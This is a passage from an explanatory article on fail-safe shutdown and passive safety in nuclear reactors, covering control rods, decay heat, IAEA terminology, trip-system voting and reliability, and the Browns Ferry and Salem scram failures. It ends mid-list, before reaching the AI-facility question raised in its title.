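# Fail-safe shutdown and passive safety in nuclear reactors, and whether AI-run facilities could have an equivalent

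## What does a reactor need in order to shut down safely, and what does "fail-safe" mean?

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, and most nuclear power plants use that heat to raise steam for a turbine. To shut a reactor down safely, the splitting has to stop, and then something has to carry off the heat that the fuel keeps giving out for a long time afterwards. Designers have tried for decades to make both happen by default when something fails. For example, if the electricity fails, the control rods fall into the core, and if the pumps stop, the coolant keeps circulating because hot fluid is lighter than cold. The usual terms for such arrangements are "fail-safe", "passive" and "inherent". They mean different things, but people, including those in the industry, have often used them loosely.

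Railway brakes and industrial robots use versions of the same idea. The idea is also appealing for a facility run by an AI system, because a protection that works by default does not need the cooperation of whatever is in control. How far that appeal is justified depends on what has to happen inside a reactor when it shuts down.

### Stopping the chain reaction

A neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium-235 nucleus by hitting it. This split, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, which sustains the reaction. The rest leak out of the core or are absorbed without causing fission.

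Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the balance between neutrons produced and neutrons lost. Physicists express this balance as the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. At k = 1 the reaction holds steady and the reactor is "critical", which is its normal running condition. Below 1 the reactor is subcritical and its power falls. Above 1 it is supercritical and its power rises. Small departures from 1 compound over generations. In a worked example from the US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, 1,000 neutrons with a k of 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations.

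Engineers mostly talk about reactivity, which is the distance from that steady state:

reactivity = (k − 1) / k

A k of 1.002 gives a reactivity of about +0.002, and a k of 0.998 gives about −0.002. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

In a water-cooled reactor, a neutron bounces around for very roughly a ten-thousandth of a second before it causes the next fission. If every neutron came out at the moment of fission, the 50 generations in the DOE example would take about five milliseconds. Power would rise 10% in that time and, on paper, would multiply by several hundred million in a full second, too fast for any operator or motor to keep up.

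Reactors are controllable because a small fraction of their neutrons are released late. Most neutrons are "prompt" and emerge within about a ten-trillionth of a second of fission. But some fission fragments release a neutron only when they decay, with half-lives from a fraction of a second to almost a minute. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* puts the delayed share at 0.0065 (0.65%) for uranium-235 and 0.0021 (0.21%) for plutonium-239. As long as the reactivity stays below this share, prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction. It also needs the delayed neutrons, so power climbs over seconds instead of milliseconds.

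Reactivity can be measured in dollars. One dollar ($1) equals the delayed-neutron fraction of the fuel, and a cent is a hundredth of that. At $1 the reactor is "prompt critical", which means it no longer needs delayed neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, so they no longer slow the rise in power. The unit is useful because the same disturbance can be harmless with one fuel but bring a reactor using another close to prompt critical. A reactivity of +0.002 is about 31 cents with uranium-235 and about 95 cents with plutonium-239.

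Operators and computers adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain elements that absorb neutrons, such as boron, cadmium, hafnium, silver or indium. Pushing the rods into the core lowers reactivity, and pulling them out raises it. Some reactors have separate rods for coarse adjustment, fine adjustment and emergencies, while others use the same rods for all three. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram or trip, the rods enter the core quickly and add a large amount of negative reactivity at once.

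A control rod's effect depends on its position as well as its speed. Neutrons are most concentrated in the middle of the core, so the rod has its largest effect there. In the figures for one DOE exercise, moving a rod an inch in the middle of the core changes the reactivity six times as much as moving it an inch at either end. A rod that starts fully out therefore has little effect in its first few inches, and one that sticks near the top contributes very little to the shutdown.

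Designers make the rods insert fast enough during a scram to protect the reactor in every upset they expect during its life. They normally also cap how fast the drives can pull rods out, to limit the damage if something keeps withdrawing them. If the motor and gearing set that cap, neither a confused operator nor a faulty computer can exceed it.

After a scram, delayed neutrons keep a dwindling number of fissions going for some minutes. Reactivity also rises again after the rods go in. In most water-cooled designs, it rises as the water cools and becomes denser. It rises further over the next few days as xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, decays. The rods therefore need to absorb enough neutrons to keep the core subcritical, with some margin, when it's cold and free of xenon. In its *Full-Text Glossary*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reserves the term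 "cold shutdown" for a coolant system that has come down to atmospheric pressure and below 200 °F (93 °C).

### Removing the heat that remains

Even if all of this works perfectly, the reactor still produces heat, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Control rods have no effect on this decay heat, because they act on neutrons and the fragments would decay at the same rate without any neutrons around.

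The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts decay heat at 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown. It then declines, quickly at first and afterwards very slowly. A single radioactive substance decays exponentially, but spent fuel is a mixture of a great many, with half-lives from seconds to centuries, and the mixture has a much longer tail than an exponential curve. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, captures that tail with a small power of time:

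P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds.

Take a large reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat for a year, so that T is about 31.5 million seconds. After one hour, t is 3,600. The first term in the bracket comes to 0.194 and the second to 0.032. The difference is about 0.163, and multiplying by 0.0622 gives 0.0101, or 1.0% of full power. That is 30 MW. The same calculation at other times gives:

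| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 76 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW |

That one percent is 30 MW, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second if the water is already at boiling point. The heat also declines slowly, falling by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* explains that if nothing removes this heat, the core heats up until the fuel melts. Fuel that has left the reactor needs cooling too.

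The running time T matters because fragments take time to accumulate. By the same formula, a reactor that had run for one day would give 17 MW an hour after shutdown, compared with 30 MW after a year's run. This is one reason why there is much less heat to remove after a short test at low power than after the shutdown of a plant in commercial service.

The formula is good enough for the argument here but not for design work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* says the laboratory's engineers could not find the formula in either of the papers usually cited for it, so even the credit to Way and Wigner is doubtful. They also note that its constant varies a little between textbooks. They expect formulas of this kind to overestimate decay heat by a factor of two or less, and to be most useful for the first few days. The 30-day figure in the table is therefore probably too high.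 For careful work there are standard curves, which ISO (2022), the international standards body, revised using fits to laboratory measurements for roughly the first day and a mixture of measurement and simulation after that.

Even with these corrections, stopping fission takes seconds and, once the rods are in, mostly means leaving them there. Removing decay heat takes weeks at least, and it requires somewhere for the heat to go and a path to get there. If the heat isn't removed, it can destroy the reactor even after fission has been stopped successfully.

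### What the words mean

By the late 1980s the nuclear industry was promoting new designs as "passively safe" or "inherently safe", generally without defining either term and sometimes with contradictory definitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, convened specialists to clarify the terms and published the result as *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The specialists accepted no definition that would have let someone call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

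**Inherent** is the strongest of the terms. An inherent safety characteristic eliminates a specified hazard through the choice of materials or design concept, so protection from that hazard doesn't depend on any component working. The document's example is a plant that contains nothing combustible, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else goes wrong. The standard is all-or-nothing and applies to one hazard at a time. For a whole reactor to qualify, the design would have to eliminate every inherent hazard, including the fission products and their decay heat, excess reactivity, and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. The IAEA judged this apparently impossible at practical power levels and advised against calling an entire plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification. Fission products alone prevent any reactor that has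 run from qualifying, because they produce the decay heat shown in the table.

**Passive** and **active** describe how safety equipment works when the hazard is still present. A passive component needs no external input to operate, and any component that does is active. A passive system has only passive components, or uses active ones in a very limited way to start a passive process. For example, a valve might open on a signal, after which water flows downhill until the tank is empty.

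An early draft of this definition used "no moving parts" as the criterion, with exceptions such as rupture discs and check valves (valves that let fluid through in one direction only). Some of the group objected to counting check valves as passive, mainly because they didn't consider them reliable enough. The drafters eventually based the definition on the principle of operation rather than reliability, because either kind of component can be reliable or unreliable depending on how well it is engineered. A passive device is therefore not necessarily more reliable than an active one. It is protected from some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing, but not from others, such as structural failure and "willful human interference", which the document lists. The document also notes that active systems have variable controls that can do a safety job more precisely,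 which may be useful during an accident.

A component or system is **fail-safe** with respect to a given failure if that failure leads *directly* to a safe condition.

A component is fail-safe only with respect to a particular failure. Suppose a control rod hangs from an electromagnet above the core. If the current fails, the magnet releases the rod and it drops, so the rod is fail-safe with respect to loss of current. If its guide tube has warped and the rod jams halfway, it isn't fail-safe with respect to that. Backup equipment is a different case. If a cooling pump loses power, a diesel generator may start and run a second pump. This may be an excellent arrangement, but it isn't fail-safe by the IAEA's definition, because safety depends on another machine working.

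The dropped rod also does not remove decay heat. "Fail-safe shutdown" normally refers to stopping fission, and the same power cut that drops the rods can stop the cooling pumps too.

### What it takes to reach a safe state and stay there

An appendix to the 1991 document contains what is probably its most useful idea for anyone outside the nuclear industry. Safety equipment has at least two states, the one that it's in normally and the one that it has to be in when there's trouble. To get from one to the other, the IAEA reasons, it needs:

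- something to initiate the change, either a signal or a change in a physical quantity such as temperature (the document calls this "intelligence", in quotation marks);
- a force or source of power to carry the change out;
- a means of continuing to work in the new state.

Equipment is passive if it supplies all of these itself, and active if it depends on outside inputs. Because equipment can be self-contained to different degrees, the appendix ranks four categories of passivity.

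When the magnet holding a control rod loses current, gravity pulls the rod into the core and the rod's own weight keeps it there. The rods must absorb enough neutrons to keep the core subcritical as it cools, but keeping it subcritical requires no further supply of anything.

The last of these, staying in the safe condition, is harder to achieve with decay heat. If the pumps stop, the coolant can circulate naturally as hot fluid rises and cold fluid sinks. The temperature difference starts and drives this flow without outside help, but the heat still has to go somewhere. If it goes into a tank of water, the tank will eventually boil dry, and by the formula above a large reactor still has megawatts of heat to remove a month later. The IAEA calls the time that a plant can manage without anyone acting the "grace period", and it insists that a figure for it is meaningless without stating which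 accidents it covers and how much radiation counts as acceptable.

The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, replaces a 1997 guide and describes the 1991 document as still the most common reference for classifying passive components and systems. It repeats the advice against "inherently safe" and also discourages "walk away safe". It has no entry for "fail-safe", so the 1991 definition still applies. The one substantive change is in how a passive system may start. The 1991 document allowed an outside signal to trigger a passive process but excluded manual initiation, because freedom from human action was part of the appeal. The IAEA now defines a passive system as one that starts "automatically or manually", so a cooling system that starts only when somebody presses a button can be called "passive".

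## How does cutting the power drop the control rods?

In most power reactors, electricity keeps the control rods out of the core, and the rods go in when the current stops. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip. Its advantage is that a broken wire or a failed power supply has the same effect as a deliberate order to shut down. The reactor protection system (RPS) cuts the current, and it works differently in the two main types of water-cooled reactor.

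### Pressurized water reactors: rods that fall

A pressurized water reactor keeps its coolant water under enough pressure to stay liquid and makes steam in a separate circuit. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* explains how a trip works in a common American design with four coolant loops. Excessive coolant pressure is one possible cause.

Four sensors measure this pressure in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates it. Each sensor has its own channel, where electronics compare the reading with a fixed limit called the setpoint. Each channel ends in a bistable, a two-state switch that trips if the reading passes the setpoint.

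The four bistables operate relays in two identical sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. Each train checks whether at least two of the four pressure channels have tripped. If they have, the train's undervoltage driver card stops the current to the "undervoltage coil" in a trip breaker, a large switch on the power supply to the rods. This current normally keeps the breaker closed, so the breaker opens when the current stops.

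The breakers for the two trains are in series on the same supply, so opening either one cuts the power to all the rod drives. The electromagnets in the drives then release 40 to 60 clusters of rods, which fall into the core.

The breakers are upstream of the equipment that moves the rods during normal operation. Once a breaker opens, the drives have no power to hold the rods up, so an order from an operator or a control computer to keep them up has no effect, however badly the controller has malfunctioned.

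Each breaker also has a second coil, the shunt trip, which normally carries no current and opens the breaker when it receives some. The shunt trip is a backup in case the undervoltage mechanism sticks. It can't work without power, but a loss of power releases the undervoltage coil anyway. After the breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically in 1983, the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to make the shunt trip automatic as well, according to the NRC's *Issue 115*. Combustion Engineering plants already had this feature. If one of the two coils is out of service, the NRC lets a plant keep running for up to 48 hours before it must take further action, because the NRC judges that the other coil would very probably still work.

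Babcock & Wilcox plants hold their rods with roller nuts that grip a screw. When the power is cut, the nuts disengage and the rods fall. According to the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS System Description*, each drive has two power supplies, and a trip has to interrupt both. These plants can also cut the current to at least some of the rods electronically, without the breakers, so they may still shut down if every breaker jams. Under that description, a trip succeeds if 20% of the rods go in, spread evenly through the core. That is enough to bring the power to zero while the reactor is hot, so a few jammed rods don't prevent a scram, although keeping the core subcritical as it cools takes more.

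### Boiling water reactors: rods pushed in from below

A boiling water reactor makes steam inside the reactor vessel. The equipment that dries the steam sits above the core, so the rods enter from below. Gravity would pull them out, so inserting them requires another source of energy.

The NRC's *General Electric RPS System Description* takes as its example Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which has 185 control rods. Each rod has its own piston and its own accumulator, a tank of water under pressure. Two larger valves, the scram valves, control the flow of water to and from the piston. Compressed air holds them shut, and two small electric "pilot" valves keep the air in place. A trip then happens in four steps:

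1. The protection system cuts the current to both pilot valves.
2. The pilot valves let the air escape.
3. The scram valves open, because no air is holding them shut.
4. Water from the accumulator pushes the piston and the rod upward. The water above the piston drains into the scram discharge volume, a space that all 185 drives share.

Once the rod is in, a mechanical latch keeps it in place. If only the outlet valve opens, the reactor's own water pressure can still drive the rod in, but more slowly.

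Losing either electricity or compressed air therefore inserts the rods. But the water above the pistons must flow into the discharge volume. If that volume is already full, no rod can go in, even if the pilot valves work. Level switches should trip the reactor before that much water collects. In 1980, 76 of 185 rods failed to insert fully at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama after a problem with this volume. The NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* treats this event as the most important of several in those years.

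The design also has two backup scram valves, which empty the air line that feeds all the rods. Like the shunt trip, they need current to act, so they do not work in a blackout, when the pilot valves should release the air anyway. But they can insert the rods if pilot valves stick after losing power.

### Why the channels vote

With only one pressure sensor, a single fault could prevent a necessary trip or cause an unnecessary one. An unnecessary, or "spurious", trip is safe as far as the chain reaction is concerned, but it interrupts the electricity supply and changes the plant's temperature suddenly. Protection systems reduce both risks by using several channels and requiring some agreement between them.

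The pressure trip in the Westinghouse design needs any two of its four channels, which is called "two-out-of-four" logic. General Electric plants use "one-out-of-two taken twice" instead. Channels A and C belong to one trip system and channels B and D to another, and a scram needs at least one channel from each. If only A and C trip, half of the pilot valves lose current and the rods stay where they are. Lochbaum (2013) notes in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* that the two channels don't have to measure the same thing. High pressure in the reactor on channel A and high pressure in the surrounding containment on channel D would together cause a scram.

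Some invented numbers show what voting achieves. Suppose that each channel fails to trip 1% of the time when it should, and that the failures are independent of each other. Two-out-of-four logic then fails only if at least three channels fail together. Three particular channels fail while the fourth works with probability 0.01³ × 0.99, and there are four ways to choose the three. Adding the chance that all four fail gives:

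P = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 for a single channel.

Suppose each channel also has a 1% chance of tripping falsely in a given period. If any one channel could scram the reactor, the chance of a spurious scram would be about 4%. If a scram requires two channels to trip, the chance falls to about 6 in 10,000. A channel that loses power trips, but the reactor can keep running while someone repairs the channel.

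Voting also lets workers test or repair a channel without shutting the plant down. In the Babcock & Wilcox design, a key switch can bypass one channel, which prevents that channel from tripping. Two of the remaining three must then trip to shut down the reactor. With the same invented numbers, the chance of a failure to trip rises from 4 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. An interlock prevents anyone from bypassing a second channel at the same time.

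### When one cause disables every channel

The 4-in-a-million figure depends on the channels failing independently, but channels of the same make, maintained by the same people, may fail together. *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (Eide, 2016) describes a case in which workers used the wrong instrument to calibrate the setpoints for high water level in the pressurizer. This did not become a common-cause failure, but it could have if the mistake had been repeated across channels.

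If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four at once, the chance of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The remaining independent failures add only about 3 in a million. The system is then more than a hundred times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, although each channel is just as reliable.

The same calculation for other kinds of voting gives:

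| Trip requires | Fails to trip, all failures independent | Fails to trip, 5% of failures shared | Trips falsely, all faults independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10,000 | 4 in 100 |
| Any two of four | 4 in a million | 5 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| One of two, taken twice | 2 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

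If channels fail independently, two-out-of-four logic is about 50 times less likely to miss a trip than one-out-of-two taken twice, but the two are almost equal if a small share of failures have a common cause. A fifth identical channel would make hardly any difference. Using a different kind of device, testing more often, or having different people calibrate different channels would help more.

Most shared failures begin as gradual deterioration. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* attributes 80% of common-cause events in US protection systems to normal wear or to components drifting outside their specifications. Design and manufacturing account for 7%, and human error in operation, maintenance or procedures for 6%. Most of these events left the parts degraded but still partly working, so testing may find the problem before it disables the system.

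### Why emergency cooling often needs power to start

Emergency cooling often works on the opposite principle, energize-to-actuate, in which a signal has to supply current to start the system. This is mainly because a motor-driven pump needs power the whole time it is cooling the core. A relay could be wired to start the pump when current is lost, but in a blackout the pump couldn't run.

False starts are also more troublesome than false scrams. An unnecessary injection of emergency coolant can stress hot pipes with cold water or overfill the cooling system. If a loss of current triggered the injection, a failed power supply in a control cabinet could start it unnecessarily. Designers therefore often accept that emergency cooling needs power, and provide batteries and diesel generators.

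US rules permit both approaches. General Design Criterion 23, in *Appendix A to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers protection systems that are disconnected, lose electric power or instrument air, or face conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. The system must then fail into a safe state, or into one that the designer has shown to be acceptable "on some other defined basis". The second option allows a cooling system that does not start when its signal circuit loses power, as long as the designer can justify it.

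### How often a scram would fail

Complete failures to scram are too rare for anyone to measure their probability by counting them. Engineers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory instead calculated it for the NRC, in a series of reports numbered NUREG/CR-5500. They reviewed reports of problems with individual components, including about 15,000 for Westinghouse plants, to estimate how often each type of component failed. They then put these estimates into a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the rods from going in.

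| Reactor maker | Period of data | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | The same, if operators can also trip the reactor | Share of automatic-only figure from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 22 | 5.5 | about 95% |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 | nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 | about 99% |

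These are mean estimates with wide uncertainty. For Westinghouse, the NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives a 90% range of roughly 6 to 57 failures per million. At the mean rate, one expected failure across the roughly 50 Westinghouse plants operating at the time would have required each plant to trip about 75 times a year for all 12 years.

Nearly half of the Westinghouse figure comes from the possibility that both undervoltage driver cards fail together. Maintenance work caused this at one plant in 1989 while the reactor was shut down, and workers found the problem before the plant returned to power. The card was then redesigned and maintenance procedures were improved. In most earlier estimates, the trip breakers were the main weakness, but they contributed less than 10% when only automatic trips were counted.

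Operators reduce the Westinghouse figure by about 75%, because the manual trip signal bypasses the driver cards. They reduce the General Electric figure by only about 55%, because the manual signal in those plants passes through some of the same relays as the automatic signal and relies on the same pilot valves. If the valves are stuck, pressing the button doesn't help. A human backup is therefore worth more when it shares less equipment with the automatic system.

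The General Electric estimate is weaker for the backup scram valves. Plants did not have to report failures of these valves, so the engineers had no data on how often they failed. The engineers assumed that plants tested the valves every 18 months and that the valves failed about as often as the pilot valves, and they recommended verifying both assumptions.

The low figures also depend on continued testing. In the Combustion Engineering study, tests and routine plant tours revealed almost all the component failures, and actual trip demands revealed only two. A de-energize-to-trip design makes a loss of power obvious, but a breaker seized closed looks normal until someone tries to open it.

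These estimates are old. Eide, who also led the original Westinghouse study, wrote in 2016 that it had never been updated. Using data from 1998 to 2015, he found that the cards that do the voting had become about eight times less likely to fail on demand, at roughly 5 in 100,000. But he did not estimate common-cause failure probabilities, which dominated the original result, so his figures don't yield a new estimate for the whole system. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* (Ma, 2024) lists eight safety-system studies with data through 2022, none of which covers the reactor protection system.

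Software-based equipment is harder still to assess. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined 636 possible failures of digital equipment at US plants between 1997 and 2023. The records gave no known cause for 433 of the 489 that involved hardware. The databases also often lacked the number of times a device had to work, which is needed to calculate how often it fails. The study concluded that the data could not yet support the kind of routine reliability estimates that exist for older hardware.

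## Why did fail-safe scram systems fail at Browns Ferry and Salem?

The failure rates given above for Westinghouse and General Electric plants come from records that begin in 1984, so they leave out the two events that did most to change US rules on scram systems, at Browns Ferry in 1980 and Salem in 1983. In both, the scram signal cut the current as designed, but some or all of the rods stayed out. Water blocked the rods at Browns Ferry, and the trip breakers stuck closed at Salem.

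### Browns Ferry: no room for the water

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 were shutting the reactor down for work on its feedwater system. They had reduced power to about 35% according to Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, or about 30% according to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980). When they then scrammed the reactor manually, a routine step, 76 of the 185 control rods, all on the east side of the core, did not go fully in.

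The electrical part of the system had worked. The operators could see that all the scram valves on the east side had opened, and the rods on the west side went in normally, except for one that stopped just short. The problem was in the scram discharge volume, which receives the water from above the pistons. At Browns Ferry this volume is two sets of pipes, one for each side of the core, and the east set was already nearly full.

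A full stroke of one rod pushes out about 0.75 US gallons (2.8 litres) of water. The 92 or so drives on the east side could therefore need about 70 gallons of space, plus room for water that leaks past their seals. Lanik estimated that only about 40 of the pipes' roughly 300 gallons were free.

To try again, the operators had to make space in the discharge volume. Its high-water trip would have kept the scram valves open, so they bypassed it. They could then reset the scram, let some water drain out and scram the reactor again. It took four scrams in about 15 minutes to get all the rods in.

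| Scram | Draining time beforehand | Estimated free space on the east side | Rods not fully in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, manual | – | 40 gallons | 76 |
| Second, manual | 93 seconds | 18 gallons | 59 |
| Third, manual | 53 seconds | 10 gallons | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | Longer | – | 0 |

The fourth scram was automatic because the water level was still high when the operators switched the bypassed trip back on. Core cooling stayed normal throughout. But the plant's emergency instructions did not cover what to do if a scram failed.

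Float switches should have detected the water before the first scram. The pipes drain into a small tank, and when 50 gallons collect there, four switches scram the reactor while the pipes still have room. But the switches measured only the tank's level. Water from the east pipes reached the tank, on the west side, through a two-inch line about 150 feet long that dropped by less than two feet. The tank's own drain was much shorter, so water could leave the tank as fast as it arrived while the pipes filled up. Lanik concluded that the switches could not have given protection even if every drain had been clear.

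Investigators never determined why the water had collected. They thought something had probably blocked a drain or vent line, but they found no blockage. The first scram may have flushed it out, or workers may have removed it by accident during the inspections. Lanik found that one blockage on the west side could have filled both sets of pipes and disabled all 185 rods.

### A slow loss of air

The investigation also found an unexpected way the same system could fail. A sudden loss of compressed air inserts the rods, but a gradual loss might not. As the pressure falls, the scram valves can open slightly and let water into the discharge volume, too slowly to move the rods.

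Lanik considered a leak of 2 gallons a minute per drive feasible, though smaller leaks were more likely. With 185 drives, the total would be 370 gallons a minute, which would fill the roughly 600 gallons of space in both sets of pipes in under two minutes. After that the rods could not go in. A slow loss of air could therefore disable the scram, even though the design was fail-safe against a sudden loss. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure, so that the rods would go in before the pipes filled.

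Checks at other boiling water reactors found more faults that normal operation had not revealed. According to the NRC's *Issue 41*, two of the four level switches at Hatch Unit 2 did not work because their floats had collapsed. At Peach Bottom Units 2 and 3, incorrect parts had disabled the backup scram valves. The Idaho engineers later had no failure data for this kind of valve.

For the long-term repair, Lanik's office recommended placing the tank directly under the pipes and joining the two with a short, wide connection, so that water could not collect in the pipes without reaching the tank. It also recommended adding a second type of level sensor, because floats had caused trouble at several plants.

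### Salem: two breakers that stuck

On 22 February 1983, Salem Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when it lost an electrical supply and the water level in its steam generators fell. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened. The operators had seen the level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

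Nobody noticed the failure, because the rods fell almost exactly when they should have. The utility's review focused on why the operators had tripped the reactor, and the plant started up again. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed in the same way. This time the operators took 25 to 30 seconds to trip the reactor manually. They had seen the indication that a scram was due but thought the indicator was faulty, according to the *Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983) of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that advises the NRC.

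The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, still treated it as impossible to know which signal had tripped the reactor on 22 February. The next day, questions from NRC inspectors led the utility to re-examine the computer printout of the sequence of events, which showed that the breakers had failed on 22 February too. An NRC paper from the same year, *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, describes the Salem failures as the first in which a US commercial plant did not scram automatically on a valid signal.

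At Salem, the undervoltage coils lost their current as designed, which should have made a latch release a lever that lifts a bar and opens the breaker. The latches bound, and the levers did not open the breakers. The automatic signal went only to these coils. The later manual signal also sent current to the shunt coils, which opened the breakers. Unlike the undervoltage coils, which are designed to act on a loss of power, the shunt coils need power to work.

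The part that performed better had the lower formal status. NRC rules did not require the shunt trip to be safety grade, and the plant's safety analysis did not count on it (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Evaluation*).

### How the breakers came to stick

In December 1973, about nine years before the failures at Salem, a breaker of the same model failed a test at the H. B. Robinson plant because of friction in its undervoltage attachment. Early in 1974, Westinghouse advised plants to inspect and clean these breakers, initially every six months, and to lubricate the latch lightly. Salem had no preventive maintenance program for its breakers from their installation until the 1983 failures.

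Single breakers then failed at Salem Unit 2 in August 1982 and January 1983. After the second failure, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1 as well, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. But they did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The work also received no quality-assurance review, because the work orders listed the breakers as unrelated to safety, even though the plant's safety report listed them as part of the reactor trip system. Both Unit 1 breakers opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they failed together, so one successful operation after maintenance was poor evidence that they would keep working.

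Westinghouse examined one of the failed attachments and attributed the failure to maintenance, not to design or manufacture. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and someone had lubricated the device and worked it by hand before the examination, so the evidence was no longer intact. The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, found dust, wear, nicked surfaces and a lack of lubrication. The latch surfaces also appeared not to have been smoothed by hand, a step Westinghouse had added to its manufacturing in 1973. Dircks's staff concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance.

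The design left little room for such neglect. Roger Mattson, who presented the findings of the NRC's Salem task force to the ACRS subcommittee, said the undervoltage attachment produced only slightly more force than it needed to open the breaker. The manufacturers had considered the breakers reliable because they were widely used outside the nuclear industry. But that experience was mainly with the shunt trip, not the undervoltage attachment that the automatic scram depended on.

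The NRC later estimated a 0.23% chance of core damage for each of the two events. The model assumed a 10% chance that the operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. It did not account for the reactor's low power, which probably made the real events less dangerous.

### The dispute over how likely a failed scram was

Engineers call a foreseeable upset, such as a loss of feedwater, an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) if the control rods do not go in. In a pressurized water reactor, the steam generators can then boil dry while the core is still producing power, and the coolant pressure rises sharply. In a boiling water reactor, steam can overheat the pool of water meant to condense it, and the containment may fail.

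The argument over how seriously to take the risk of scram failure began long before Browns Ferry. Lochbaum (2015), in *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, traces it using a history by David Okrent, a longtime ACRS member. In December 1967 the ACRS wrote that the design of reactor protection systems was unsatisfactory. The reactor makers saw no problem, and they and the utilities opposed the changes regulators proposed in the 1970s.

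Much of the disagreement was about how often scram systems fail. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), estimates in the 1970s ranged from 3 to 110 failures per million demands. They depended on whether analysts counted naval reactor experience, which past failures they included, and whether they treated the two types of water-cooled reactor separately.

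*Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will it ever end?* (Hanauer, 1979) gave the NRC staff's side. The staff had proposed a numerical safety target, but reviewers inside and outside the agency doubted that anyone could estimate the probability of such rare shared failures well enough to use one. The staff dropped the target and proposed choosing modifications by engineering judgment instead. Hanauer considered the existing risk acceptably small but thought it could become unacceptable.

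One event in each type of reactor then changed the estimates considerably. Before Salem, the NRC staff estimated the failure rate for Westinghouse plants at 30 per million demands. Afterwards, the staff divided one failure by 4,975 demands, which gives about 200 per million. The table compares that method with the Idaho study described earlier.

| Method | Westinghouse, failures per million demands | General Electric, failures per million demands |
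|---|---|---|
| One event divided by demands up to 1983 | 201 | 190 |
| One event divided by demands up to 1995 | 98 | 123 |
| Calculated from component failures, 1984–1995 | 22 | 5.8 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about four for Westinghouse and about twenty for General Electric. A count of one event is weak evidence, and it treats a partial failure at Browns Ferry and a successful manual trip at Salem as complete failures. William Kerr, who chaired the ACRS subcommittee, objected to counting Salem as a failure because operators had scrammed the reactor. But the NRC acknowledged that the model used in the component method may leave out some ways the system can fail. Such a model could easily omit a detail like the long drain line at Browns Ferry.

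### What the NRC required

The NRC responded to Salem first with Generic Letter 83-28, which it sent to plant owners on 8 July 1983. Besides the automatic shunt trip described earlier, the letter made other demands, which the NRC's *Issue 75* sets out. They correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- Owners had to analyse every unscheduled shutdown and decide whether the plant was safe to restart, and they had to have the recorded data to do so.
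- They had to identify every component needed for a trip as safety-related in the documents that workers use, including work orders.
- They had to keep manufacturers' advice up to date and include it in plant instructions.
- They had to test equipment after maintenance and test the different ways of tripping the reactor separately.

The ATWS rule, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in June 1984. It assumes that a scram may fail despite all this, and it requires further equipment to shut the reactor down or limit the damage. The requirements in the NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* depend on the type of reactor:

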